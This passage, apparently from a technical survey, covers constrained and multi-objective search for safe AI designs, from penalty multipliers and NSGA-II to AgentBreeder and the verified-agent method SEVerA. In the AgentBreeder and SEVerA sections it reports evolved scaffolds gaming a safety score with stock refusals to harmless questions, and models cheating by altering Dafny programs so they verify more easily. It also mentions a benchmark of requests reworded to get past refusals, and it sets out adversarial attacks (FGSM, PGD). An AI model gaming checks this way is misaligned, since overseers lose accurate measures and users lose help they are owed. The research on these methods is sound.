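MnasNet's formula also fails if a violation rate replaces latency. Unlike latency, a measured violation rate is often zero, and zero to the power −0.07 is infinite. A scaffold that solved one task in a hundred with no observed violations would score higher than every scaffold with an observed violation. The strict version avoids this by ignoring differences in violation rate below the limit.

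### Multipliers that the search adjusts

Instead of fixing λ in advance, the search can raise it while candidates exceed the limit and lower it when they have room to spare. λ is then a Lagrange multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the usual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − c)),

where η is a step size. Without the max, λ could turn negative and reward violations. In an evolutionary search, a generation could go like this:

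1. Score every candidate with the current λ and find the winner.
2. Subtract the limit from the winner's violation rate.
3. Multiply the difference by η and add it to λ.
4. Select parents in the next generation with the new λ.

With η = 50, when D wins at λ = 2, its excess of 0.02 raises λ by 1, to 3. C and D then tie at 0.92. If D wins the tie, λ rises to 4, where D scores 0.98 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.90 and loses to C. C is exactly at the limit, so λ stays at 4.

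If C's violation rate were 0.5%, λ would fall by 0.25 in each generation that C won, until D won again. The last generation's winner may therefore be infeasible, so the search needs a separate record of the best feasible candidate.

Multipliers have saved a lot of trial and error in architecture search. In *You Only Search Once*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022) first tried fixed penalty weights (λ). They needed λ = 0.001 to get a network that ran in 24 milliseconds, and any λ above 0.25 produced networks consisting only of skip connections, which pass data on unchanged. They estimated that tuning λ usually takes about ten searches. When they used a learned multiplier that started at zero, one search per target came within 0.2 milliseconds of each of six targets. Four of the six networks slightly exceeded their targets, which matters little for most phones but would violate a strict safety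 limit. *Exploring Deep-to-Shallow Transformable Neural Networks for Intelligent Embedded Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of learned multiplier.

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty weights with a multiplier on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. The multiplier method was 84% accurate at the limit, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. They acknowledge that a finer set of weights might have contained one that worked.

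They also point out that raising a limit from 1% to 2% is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty weight has much the same effect but looks like routine tuning. This difference in accountability matters directly for safety limits. A multiplier keeps the limit explicit in the problem. It also helps when few candidates are feasible, because a λ that never stops growing often means that nothing in the search space can meet the limit.

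This method is sensitive to noise because each update depends on a measured violation rate. With η = 50 and tests of 100 runs, chance alone typically moves λ by about 0.5 per generation when the winner's true violation rate is 1%. A smaller step or an average over several generations would make λ steadier, but the search would react more slowly when a candidate like D appears.

### What a linear multiplier misses

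Multiplier methods usually use a linear score, f − λ(g − c), which has no max(0, ·) term and so rewards violation rates below the limit. This score is easier to optimise with gradients, and measurement noise averages out. However, it can make the best feasible design impossible to find.

Suppose the search space has only three designs and the limit is again 1%. P has a violation rate of 0% and an accuracy of 0.80, Q has 1% and 0.85, and R has 3% and 0.98. Q is the best feasible design.

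| Design | Linear score, λ = 4 | λ = 6 | λ = 8 | Augmented score, λ = 6, μ = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

P's linear score is 0.80 + 0.01λ, so Q beats P only if λ is below 5. R's score is 0.98 − 0.02λ, so Q beats R only if λ is above 6.5. No value of λ meets both conditions, so Q never has the highest score.

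An adjustable multiplier doesn't help. With η = 50, it can settle into a cycle of 6.7, 6.2 and 5.7, in which P wins twice and R once. Over the cycle, accuracy averages 0.86 and the violation rate averages exactly 1%, which satisfies the constraint on average. But a search that returns one design returns either P, which is less accurate than it needs to be, or R, which breaks the rule three times as often as allowed.

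A linear score can pick out only designs on the outer edge of a graph of accuracy against violation rate. The straight line from P to R passes through 0.86 at a violation rate of 1%, and Q lies just below it, so a linear score can't select Q. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this happens in a small continuous problem, where every fixed weight leads either to a solution that ignores the constraint or to one that is far too cautious. They add that checking for this failure in advance requires knowing the trade-off curve, which the search is meant to find.

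The one-sided penalty from the start avoids this gap, since it gives P no credit for being below the limit, and Q wins for any λ above 6.5. Another remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term with its own weight μ:

score = f − λv − (μ/2)v², where v = max(g − c, −λ/μ).

The squared term penalises large violations much more heavily. It would also penalise candidates for being far below the limit, so the definition of v sets a minimum of −λ/μ. With λ = 6 and μ = 400, Q becomes the top-ranked candidate.

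However, the squared term increases the penalty from noise. If each test has 100 runs, random variation in Q's measured rate lowers its average score by about 0.02, to 0.83. P has no violations, so its score stays at 0.84, again higher than Q's average. With 1,000 runs, Q's average falls by only 0.002, so Q still scores higher.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses the augmented Lagrangian to evolve neural networks that control simulated robots. The algorithm updates λ and μ from averages over the population. It then runs a statistical test to find situations in which the evolved controller breaks a requirement, and adds any it finds to the search. When a test finds none, the loop ends and the algorithm certifies, at a chosen confidence level, that the controller's failure probability is below a chosen value. The paper reports a controller with which a simulated humanoid never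 falls, although a statistical certificate can only show that falls are rare.

An augmented Lagrangian doesn't guarantee progress. In *Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization* (2025), an evolution strategy that used one improved its solution 84 times in about 5,000 evaluations, for a total gain of 1.2%, and then stopped improving. The paper attributes the early gains to the changing multipliers, which let the search move along the edge of the feasible region. The experiment used a simplified version of the strategy to handle thousands of variables, so the constraint method may not have caused the stall.

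### Rules for comparing candidates

A tournament needs to know only which candidate wins, so it can do without a combined score. Kalyanmoy Deb published a simple set of feasibility rules in 2000:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Between two feasible candidates, the fitter one wins.
3. Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

Under these rules, C beats D no matter how accurate D is, and Q beats both P and R. The rules include no trade-off between accuracy and violations, so there is no weight to tune, and a later gain in accuracy can't make up for a violation.

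Feasibility rules can also save computation, because an infeasible candidate doesn't need a fitness score. *elasticAI.explorer* (2026), a framework for hardware-aware search, checks hard constraints first and can stop a trial as soon as one fails. A safety test could also stop early. If the search allows three violations in 300 runs, it can end the test at the fourth violation. A scaffold with a 10% violation rate would reach that point after about 40 runs on average.

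The rules' weakness is the sharp boundary between passing and failing. In a test of 100 runs that allows one violation, Q has about a 26% chance of showing two or more, which would rank it below every candidate that passed, including one with an accuracy of 0.10. R has about a 19% chance of passing, in which case it beats Q on accuracy. A search that never retests its survivors will keep that lucky result indefinitely. Testing R for another 100 runs and pooling the results, with two violations allowed in 200, cuts its chance of passing to about 6%. A fixed penalty would also let a lucky R through, but it would penalize an unlucky Q less severely.

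The rules can also misdirect a search when few candidates are feasible. Until the first feasible candidate appears, selection depends only on how much each candidate violates the constraint, so a search over scaffolds may move towards programs that refuse most tasks. Once such a program is feasible, it ranks above every capable scaffold that is slightly over the limit. Adding a minimum accuracy as a second constraint prevents this.

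Thomas Runarsson and Xin Yao's stochastic ranking, also from 2000, treats the feasibility boundary less strictly. It sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours in a list. If both are feasible, the fitter one moves up. If not, fitness still decides with a fixed probability, usually about 0.45, and otherwise the one with the smaller violation moves up. This gives capable candidates just over the limit a chance to become parents, along with any good candidate that tested badly by chance. But R may end up at the top of the list, so the ranking is suitable for choosing parents but not the final design.

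The epsilon-constraint method gives the same kind of leeway in a more predictable way. In its evolutionary form, the search treats any candidate whose excess is at most ε as feasible, then applies Deb's rules. It reduces ε over time, for example by

ε(t) = ε₀(1 − t/T)^p,

where t is the generation and T is the generation at which ε reaches zero. With ε₀ = 0.03 and p = 1, R counts as feasible for the first third of the schedule and leads the population. After that it counts as infeasible, and Q can take over. This seems the best of the three when feasible candidates are scarce, because the search can develop capable designs first and make them safer later. It also tolerates small measurement errors while ε is large. But it depends on finding safer relatives of R in time, and it deliberately breeds from unsafe candidates, which is acceptable only if the trials themselves can do no harm.

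The name comes from an older method that maximises one objective and limits each of the others. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this method can reach every trade-off on the Pareto front, including those, like Q, that a weighted sum misses.

### Evidence from hardware-aware search

Recent experiments suggest that these problems are common in practice. In *Constraint-Guided Hardware-Aware NAS Through Gradient Modification*, De Ruyter, Verbeke and Hallez (2026) compared their method, ConNAS, with five existing ones: ProxylessNAS, FBNet, TAS, TF-NAS and HDX. The benchmark they used records the accuracy of about 48,000 small image classifiers, so they could compare each result with the best design that met the limit. That design is usually unknown.

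The experiments used seven limits, or combinations of limits, on latency, energy, memory, parameters and operations. Between 43% and 63% of the designs met each one. Each method ran five times per setting. The last column below shows how far each method fell short of the best feasible design on CIFAR-100, a standard image task, under the parameter limit.

| Method | Treatment of the limit | Runs within the limit | Accuracy lost |
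|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | Adds a charge for all resource use | 35 of 35 | 17.8 points |
| FBNet | Multiplies the loss by a power of resource use | 16 of 35 | No feasible result |
| TAS | Penalises use above the limit, rewards use below it | 8 of 35 | No feasible result |
| TF-NAS | Penalises only the excess | 35 of 35 | 5.3 points |
| HDX | Charges for all use and corrects training steps above the limit | 35 of 35 | 17.2 points |
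| ConNAS | Overrides the accuracy signal above the limit | 35 of 35 | 2.7 points |

FBNet and TAS often missed the limit, while ProxylessNAS and HDX met it but with major trade-offs. TF-NAS, which uses a one-sided penalty, did best of the five.

Stricter limits made the failures more extreme. When only 10% of designs met the latency limit, every run of ProxylessNAS, FBNet and TAS exceeded it. TF-NAS and HDX met it every time, but their networks had 10% accuracy on a ten-class task, no better than guessing. These networks resemble the scaffold that refuses every task. ConNAS averaged 92.05% accuracy, within one percentage point of the best feasible design.

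ProxylessNAS had exactly the same average accuracy under all three latency limits, which suggests that it returned the same network each time. That network met the two looser limits but was too slow for the strictest. When a penalty applies to all resource use regardless of the limit, the search can meet the limit only by coincidence.

Changing the penalty weight didn't reliably help. TAS exceeded the looser latency limit at all three weights tested. Raising ProxylessNAS's weight from 1 to 1.5 cut its average accuracy on the ten-class task from 92% to 43%, with very large differences between runs. The original *TF-NAS* (2020) paper found similar sensitivity when it relied on the penalty alone. With small weights, the search rarely met its 15-millisecond target, and with large ones the latency fluctuated around that target.

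ConNAS works more like a feasibility rule than a penalty. During training, it adds a push towards operations that use fewer resources only when the current network exceeds a limit. This push is always stronger than the accuracy signal, but its exact strength mattered little between 1.2 and 10 times the size of that signal. ConNAS picks its final network only from feasible ones found in the last 50 rounds of training.

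De Ruyter and colleagues, who designed the winning method, ConNAS, concede that better weights might have helped its rivals. Under the tightest energy limit, ProxylessNAS was slightly more accurate than ConNAS and also met the limit in every run. Still, a user who has to search for the right weight under each new limit loses much of the convenience that makes penalties attractive.

### From latency to safety

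The problem of setting an exchange rate between performance and a constraint isn't specific to hardware, so it should also affect safety penalties. A penalty that works at one stage of a search, or in one search space, may fail in another. Deb's rules are a better starting point for a limit that should never be traded for performance, with the limit relaxed early in the search if few candidates are feasible. Multipliers are better suited to the inner loop, where training adjusts weights by gradients and there are no pairs of candidates to compare. A search could use a multiplier when training each network and feasibility rules when choosing between the trained networks.

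Violation rates are harder to measure precisely than latency. Luo, Liu and colleagues predicted the latency of networks that took 20 to 30 milliseconds to run, with a typical error of 0.04 milliseconds. A violation rate of 1% measured over 300 runs has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, more than half the rate itself. Methods that steer precisely towards a latency target would mostly follow noise if they targeted a violation rate instead.

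ConNAS would take a lot of computation to adapt for another reason. To find the right direction, it swaps each operation in the network for every alternative and looks up the hardware cost. For safety, each swap would require a new set of test runs, unless someone had a reliable way to predict violations with little computation.

In a hardware search, researchers can also assume that the best design lies close to the limit, because larger and slower networks are usually more accurate. Bender and colleagues built their reward on that assumption. Nobody has shown that it holds for safety. Some unsafe behaviour saves effort or raises the score, but some is error, and fixing it may improve accuracy. A safety score should therefore never push candidates towards the limit on unsafe behaviour.

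The final test and later changes to the design are both reasons for a search to aim below the limit. *ENAS* (2026), which designs networks for microcontrollers, gives a bonus to networks that use at most 80% of every resource limit. This leaves room for later steps, such as compressing the weights, which may use some of it. A safety margin has to cover both the test and the later changes, so it should probably be wider.

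## Searching for trade-offs between safety and performance

Penalties and feasibility rules require someone to set a penalty weight or a limit before the search begins. Often nobody knows what limit would be sensible, because they don't know how much a given limit would reduce performance. A search can help to show this by treating safety as a second objective. It then returns a set of designs, from very safe to very capable, and people choose among them afterwards.

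### Dominance and the Pareto front

*RoCo-NAS* (Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues, 2021), a search for small and robust networks, gives the usual definition of dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

The earlier designs P, Q and R have violation rates of 0%, 1% and 3% and accuracies of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.98. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front, including Q, which no linear score could select. A new design T, with a violation rate of 2% and an accuracy of 0.95, is also on the front. Designs U (2.5% and 0.83) and V (3% and 0.90) are not, because U is worse than Q on both objectives and V is worse than T on both.

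An evolutionary population can hold many trade-offs between safety and performance at once, so nobody has to decide in advance how much performance to give up for a given gain in safety. Dong and colleagues count this among the main reasons to use evolution for trustworthy AI.

### How NSGA-II sorts and spreads a population

The most common algorithm for this is NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. With a population of N candidates, one generation goes like this:

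1. Create N offspring by crossover and mutation, and pool them with their N parents.
2. Sort the pool into fronts. The first front holds every candidate that nothing in the pool dominates. Set those aside, and the non-dominated candidates among the rest form the second front, and so on.
3. Fill the next population one front at a time, until a front has more candidates than there are places left.
4. From that front, keep the candidates with the largest crowding distance.

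The crowding distance measures how much empty space surrounds a candidate on its front. For each objective, the algorithm divides the gap between the candidate's two neighbours by the full range of the front. It then adds up the results across objectives. Candidates at the ends of the front get an infinite distance.

Suppose N is 3 and the pool contains the six designs above. The first front has four members, P, Q, T and R, for three places. P and R are at the ends, so they stay. Q's neighbours are P and T, so its crowding distance is 2/3 + 0.15/0.18 = 1.50. T's neighbours are Q and R, so its distance is 2/3 + 0.13/0.18 = 1.39. Q has the larger distance and takes the last place. The algorithm also picks parents by comparing fronts first and crowding distance second.

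### Adding a hard limit

Constrained dominance adds a limit to this sorting. It works like Deb's feasibility rules, except that it compares two feasible candidates by dominance instead of fitness.

With a limit of 1%, P, Q and T survive. Only P and Q meet the limit, so the third place goes to T, which exceeds it by less than U, V or R does. The search will drop T as soon as it has three feasible designs.

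The violation rate can be both an objective and a constraint, as it is here. The search then keeps looking for designs that are safer than the limit requires, so the user gets some designs with a margin for the final test.

### Why a front still needs a decision

Without a limit, the front would keep R even if R broke the rule in half of all runs, because no other design matches its accuracy and its infinite crowding distance protects it from removal. At the other end, the front keeps a scaffold that refuses every task until the search finds a more useful one that also has no violations. NSGA-II can therefore fill much of its population with designs that nobody would use. Some of them may have useful offspring, for example by passing a capable component to a safer design. But the algorithm has no basis for preferring Q to R as the final product, so someone has to pick a point on the front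 or set a limit.

Measurement noise can also distort a front more than it distorts a single score. In a test of 100 runs, R has about a 5% chance of showing no violations. If that happens, R appears to dominate P, Q and T and pushes them all off the first front. With 20 designs like R in the search, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets such a result. Retesting any candidate that suddenly dominates many others would catch most of these cases.

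### Adversarial inputs

Much of the evidence on this kind of search comes from image classifiers and adversarial inputs. An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change that an attacker chose in order to cause an error. The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the network's loss, so the attack moves every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. The usual bound, ε = 8/255, lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other attacks limit the total size of the change, measured by the L2 norm. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a much stronger attack than FGSM, starts from a random point within the bound and takes many small steps.

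Researchers usually report the share of images that a network classifies correctly under attack. This figure is an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack might find errors that a weaker one missed. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (Liu and Jin, 2021) shows a photograph of a panda that a network still recognises after FGSM but labels a toy poodle after PGD, a stronger attack. Two harder tests are the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

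The usual defence against adversarial attacks is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. This helps most architectures, so researchers who use it in a search have to show separately how much the architecture itself contributed.

### Evolving robust networks

Liu and Jin's algorithm, MORAS, searches over cells, which are small groups of operations repeated throughout the network. Each connection in a cell performs one of eight operations, such as pooling or convolution. MORAS uses NSGA-II to minimise both the error on ordinary images and the error under attack. It tests each candidate against one of five attacks, picked at random. Since some attacks are stronger than others, it compares the candidate's error with the average error of 18 hand-designed networks under the same attack.

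Making each attack a separate objective would have given six objectives. In a pool of 60 candidates with random scores, about 5 are non-dominated with two unrelated objectives and about 40 with six, so dominance would hardly guide the search. The real number would be lower because results under different attacks are related, but adding an objective for every safety measure causes the same problem. This is another reason to treat extra safety measures as constraints.

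MORAS evaluated 1,500 designs, giving each 15 rounds of fast adversarial training on 10,000 images. Liu and Jin then retrained the four designs on the final front with all 50,000 training images. They also searched for ordinary accuracy alone and trained the best design from that search the same way, so any difference comes from the design. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the best MORAS network kept 39.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 37.0% for the accuracy-only network. But another of the four did worse than the accuracy-only network on both ordinary and attacked images, because MORAS had ranked the designs after brief training and full training changed the order.

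One of the five attacks, the basic iterative method, may also have been faulty. It is nearly the same as PGD without the random start, and Liu and Jin ran both with the same bound and number of steps. Yet their networks scored about 74% under the basic iterative method and below 40% under PGD. If the basic iterative method was too weak as they ran it, roughly a fifth of the robustness scores in the search were poor measures of robustness.

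The follow-up, MORAS-SH, avoids training each candidate by taking every candidate's weights from one large, adversarially trained network (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022, *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*). The search space has four kinds of block and four choices for each connection, including no connection. The search tests candidates on a fifth of the validation images and uses FGSM instead of PGD, which makes evaluation about eight times faster. A third objective is a score predicted by a model trained on fuller evaluations. Training the large network took about two days, and the search took three.

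After full adversarial training, its networks had 85.1% to 86.0% accuracy on ordinary images and 51.6% to 52.7% under a 100-step PGD attack. ResNet-18, a common hand-designed network, had 83.9% and 51.5%. Liu and colleagues did not compare this search with one for ordinary accuracy alone, so it is unclear how much the robustness objective contributed. They also retrained six of the designs on other images. All six were more robust than ResNet-18 on house numbers, but five were less robust on a task with 100 classes.

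In *Tiny adversarial multi-objective one-shot neural architecture search* (2023), Xie, Wang and colleagues add the number of parameters as a third objective, because small networks for phones are especially easy to attack. Their method, TAM-NAS, chooses among 22 blocks and ten widths for each layer. Candidates take their weights from a shared network, which needs 1,000 rounds of adversarial training at 2.5 minutes each, or about 42 hours on one graphics processor. The search scores candidates under PGD, so the scores combine the effects of architecture and adversarial training. Designs from the front did better when trained from scratch than when fine-tuned from the shared weights. Xie and colleagues focus on attacks that have full access to the network and limit the change to each pixel, so their results provide little evidence about robustness to other kinds of attack.

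### Robustness without adversarial training

Two other searches did not use adversarial training, so the architecture's contribution to robustness is easier to see. RoCo-NAS evolves networks for accuracy, few operations and robustness. It measures robustness on 9,791 adversarial images that Geraeinejad and colleagues had generated beforehand by attacking four other networks. The search took about 9.5 GPU-days. Geraeinejad and colleagues then compared one of the resulting networks with a similar-sized network from a search without the robustness objective.

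Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, combine the two goals in a single score instead of building a front:

F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β²A).

C is the accuracy on ordinary images, and A is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right after an FGSM attack. They set β to 4 to favour ordinary accuracy, but the weight of C relative to A depends on the candidate. For the winner, with C = 0.87 and A = 0.33, a point of C counts as much as about 2.3 points of A. For a network with C = 0.80 and A = 0.15, it counts only as much as about half a point of A.

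A network can do well on this score by giving almost every image the same label, just as the scaffold that refuses every task scores well on safety. Such a network gets few images right, but an attacker will find it hard to change its answer on those. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalise any network that puts more than 90% of images in one class.

The search started from NSGA-Net, an existing evolved network, and allowed far more freedom in how layers connect. Each of the five runs evaluated 400 candidates, training each for up to 30 minutes. The search couldn't select candidates by their accuracy under PGD attacks, because without adversarial training nearly all of them would have scored zero.

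The table below shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. It compares MORAS with the winner of the search for ordinary accuracy, MORAS-SH with ResNet-18, RoCo-NAS with the network of similar size, and NERO-Net with NSGA-Net. In the NERO-Net figures, images that the network misclassified before the attack count as errors.

| Search | Training before the test | Attack | Part of the search? | Comparison network | Evolved network |
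|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORAS | Adversarial | PGD, 7 steps | Yes | 37.0% | 39.7% |
| MORAS-SH | Adversarial | PGD, 100 steps | With fewer steps | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| RoCo-NAS | Ordinary | Weak PGD | No | 51.0% | 56.6% |
| RoCo-NAS | Ordinary | C&W | No | 26.6% | 33.8% |
| NERO-Net | Ordinary | FGSM | Yes | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| NERO-Net | Ordinary | PGD, 20 steps | No | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| NERO-Net | Adversarial | AutoAttack | No | 40.0% | 34.0% |
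| NERO-Net | Adversarial | Two L2 attacks | No | 51.6% | 59.7% |

The studies used different attack settings, so the rows show gains within each study but can't be used to rank the searches. RoCo-NAS has the clearest evidence that architecture alone can help against attacks not used in the search, but that evidence comes from one pair of networks and a deliberately weak form of PGD. At its usual strength, PGD left NERO-Net's network with almost no correct answers.

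NERO-Net's network beat NSGA-Net under FGSM, the attack that guided the search, and under L2 attacks that the search did not use, but it lost by six points under AutoAttack. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the training settings suited NSGA-Net better, since their network has about eight times as many parameters. Selecting on FGSM may also have favoured designs that resist FGSM in particular.

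The other two searches tested fewer kinds of attack. Liu and Jin ran PGD with up to 50 steps on a MORAS network trained for longer, and it kept 58.4% accuracy, ten points more than a hand-designed ResNet with the same training. But the search had already used PGD. They left out C&W because they expected it to reduce the accuracy of nearly all networks to zero. The strongest test of MORAS-SH was a longer PGD attack.

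Adversarial training has a much larger effect than any of these design changes. It raised NSGA-Net's accuracy under 20-step PGD from zero to about 43% with the same architecture. Architecture search seems to add a few more points, and sometimes lowers accuracy by a few.

### AgentBreeder

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, applied the same idea to scaffolds in which several model calls work together. The search begins with seven hand-written scaffolds, including one in which several copies of the model debate the answer. Each generation has these steps:

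1. Score the new scaffolds on a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark.
2. Turn each scaffold's name and code into a list of 12 numbers, and group scaffolds with similar lists.
3. Find the Pareto front within each group.
4. Draw parents at random from these fronts, and ask a language model to change one scaffold or combine two. It makes ten new scaffolds this way.

The groups maintain variety in the kinds of scaffold, whereas crowding distance maintains variety only in their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the scaffolds, and GPT-4o mini ran inside them. Both models date from 2024. The safety benchmark, SaladData, contains harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. A language model judged each answer against yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's published principles for its models.

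Rosser and Foerster ran 20 generations for each of three capability benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The three runs cost about $600 in total. From each run, they chose the scaffold with the highest combined capability and safety, excluding any that had gamed the safety score. They also ran searches for capability alone. The table gives percentages on held-out questions. The relative gain compares each safety score with 40.8%, the best safety score among the hand-written scaffolds.

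| Benchmark | Capability, best hand-written | Capability, chosen | Safety, chosen | Relative gain in safety | Safety, capability-only search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 111% | 39.4 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 107% | 58.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 21% | 43.8 |

The paper reports an average uplift of 79.4% in safety, which is the mean of the three relative gains, not the share of safe answers. The scaffolds' average safety score was 73.2%, which is 32 percentage points above the best hand-written scaffold. More than a quarter of their answers to these requests were still unsafe, so none of them would come close to meeting a 1% limit on unsafe answers.

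The paper also says that the safer scaffolds maintained or improved capability. This is true for MMLU and GPQA, but the scaffold chosen on DROP scored 16 points below the best hand-written one. It was also far safer, and such a trade-off is normal for a point on a Pareto front.

Some of the safety gain may come from refusals. One scaffold in the GPQA run scored 95.2% on safety but 49.6% on TruthfulQA, a set of harmless questions on which the hand-written scaffolds scored 85% to 87%. Rosser and Foerster excluded such scaffolds after finding that they gave a stock refusal to questions outside their subject. The scaffold they kept in the MMLU run scored 76.0% on TruthfulQA, so it may have had a milder form of the problem. Requiring a minimum score on harmless questions during the search would have addressed the problem earlier.

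The searches for capability alone produced less safe scaffolds in all three cases, though on GPQA the gap was within the margin of error. That supports including safety in the search. However, the safety runs also gave the model extra suggestions, such as adding an agent for ethical oversight, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selection from that of the suggestions.

The baseline is uncertain too. One hand-written scaffold, Role Assignment, scored 18.0% on safety in the main experiment and the equivalent of 53.6% in another. With 53.6% as the baseline, the average uplift would be about 37%. When Rosser and Foerster reversed the safety objective, the search produced scaffolds that were vulnerable to attack.

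### Choosing between a front and a limit

A hard limit is better when a law or safety standard already sets the acceptable violation rate, or when no gain in performance could justify the harm. In those cases, a trade-off search would use up test runs on designs that nobody is allowed to use. A trade-off search is more useful when violations are minor and easy to repair, or when a team doesn't yet know how much performance it would have to give up for safety.

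In many projects, a rough trade-off search can help set the limit for a second, constrained search. On the front above, reducing the violation rate from 3% to 2% lowers accuracy by 3 points, going from 2% to 1% lowers it by 10, and removing the last 1% lowers it by 5. It is safer to write down the highest tolerable rate before anyone sees the front, because a team that sees these figures first may be tempted to settle on 2% because T looks like a good trade-off. The team can then use the front only to tighten that limit. If halving the rate lowered accuracy by half a point, for example, the team could adopt the stricter limit.

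The second search can start from the feasible designs from the first and use constrained dominance or Deb's rules. The final design still needs to be tested on fresh data.

The front shows only the best designs found so far. In this example, the 10-point drop between T and Q could mean that safer designs really are less accurate, or that the search has barely explored designs with violation rates near 1%. Searching longer in that region is worthwhile before concluding that the stricter limit reduces accuracy too much.

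## Excluding unsafe designs by construction or by proof

A search that uses penalties, limits or Pareto fronts can still propose unsafe candidates, and it relies on measurements to rank them low or reject them. A search can instead exclude unsafe designs by restricting what it can propose or by accepting only candidates that come with a proof. A proof covers every input rather than a sample, so a candidate can't pass by luck. But it covers only what is written into the specification, a machine-checkable formal statement of what a program may and may not do.

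### Restricted search spaces

*CNAS* (Gambella, Falcetta and Roveri) excludes forbidden operations from a search for image classifiers. One use is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a network on data that stays encrypted. Many such schemes support only addition and multiplication, so the network can't contain ReLU, a common operation that turns negative numbers into zero. Before the search begins, CNAS replaces every ReLU in the search space with the polynomial 0.01x² + 0.5x, so no candidate can contain one.

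CNAS limits network size with a penalty, a softer alternative to excluding oversized networks outright. The experiments set the penalty to infinity, but even this doesn't remove an oversized network from a Pareto front if that network is the most accurate.

The replacement guarantees which operations a network performs, but not how it behaves. At x = −100, for example, ReLU gives 0 and the polynomial gives 50.

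*MermaidFlow* (2025) restricts the search space for scaffolds. It represents each scaffold as a graph in Mermaid, a simple language for drawing diagrams. The nodes are mostly model calls and tools, and the arrows show where data goes. Each node's type fixes its inputs and outputs. The search can insert a node between two others only if the types match on both sides, and similar rules apply to deletion, rewiring and crossover. If the first graph is valid and every change preserves validity, all later graphs are valid.

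A language model writes the new graphs and sometimes breaks the rules, so a checker tests each graph, and the model writes another if the graph fails. The checks require a start and an end, a path through every node, valid node types, and at least two inputs for any node that combines answers. The published pseudocode allows a fixed number of attempts and returns the last graph even if every attempt failed. A language model then translates the graph into Python. More than 90% of these translations were valid programs, compared with about 50% for a search that edits Python directly.

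The paper calls these rules safety constraints, but they prevent broken programs rather than harmful ones. The prompts inside the nodes are free text, so a valid graph could contain an instruction to delete everything in a folder. The experiments cover only maths and coding problems, on which the paper's scaffolds averaged 80.75%, compared with 79.35% for the best competing method.

Structural rules could do more for safety than this. In the file-deletion example, the deletion tool could accept only inputs of the type "approved file", and only the permission check could produce that type. Every deletion would then have to go through the check, unless the scaffold had another way to delete files, such as a tool that runs arbitrary commands. The check could still make the wrong decision.

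### How SEVerA builds a verified agent

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, search for scaffolds whose outputs provably meet a specification. The user writes a precondition Φ, which describes valid inputs, and a postcondition Ψ, which describes acceptable outputs. An agent f must satisfy

for every input x: if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(x, f(x)) holds.

One of their tasks involves Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program does what it should. The verifier often needs hints, such as a statement of what remains true each time a loop repeats, and the agent's job is to write them. Models sometimes cheat by changing the program to make it easier to verify. The precondition is that the input is well-formed Dafny code. To prevent such changes, the postcondition is that the output is also well-formed and differs from the input only in the added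 hints.

The method has four steps:

1. A language model, the planner, defines each model call that the agent may use. A definition includes a contract for the output, a small program that writes the prompt, and a fallback. The fallback is ordinary code that calls no model, and the verifier must prove that it always meets the contract. In the Dafny task, it returns the original program unchanged.
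2. The planner combines these guarded calls with ordinary functions into a complete agent, itself written in Dafny. The agent can't call a model without a guard.
3. The verifier tries to prove that the whole agent meets the user's specification, assuming only that each call meets its contract. If the proof fails, the planner receives the errors and tries again.
4. If the model's weights are accessible, training adjusts them to solve more tasks and to meet the contracts more often.

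When the agent runs, each guarded call checks the model's output against the contract. If the output fails, the call tries again with a list of the conditions the output broke. After five failures, it returns the fallback.

The planner writes the contracts. If a contract is too weak, the proof in the third step fails, so a weak contract can't make the agent break the user's specification.

### Why the proof survives changes to the weights

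Training can invalidate earlier test results because new weights produce different outputs. SEVerA's proof still holds after training because it doesn't depend on the weights. Whatever the model produces, a guarded call returns either an output that has just passed the check or the fallback, and both meet the contract. Training changes only how often the agent needs the fallback.

In the paper's curve-fitting example, the program must fit noisy data with a formula whose value is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1 and at least √x for x above 1. One candidate has the form a·x^d, where neural networks supply a and d. Guards keep a between 1 and 1.5, and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Any values in these ranges satisfy both bounds, so the verifier can accept the program before training. Training then produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

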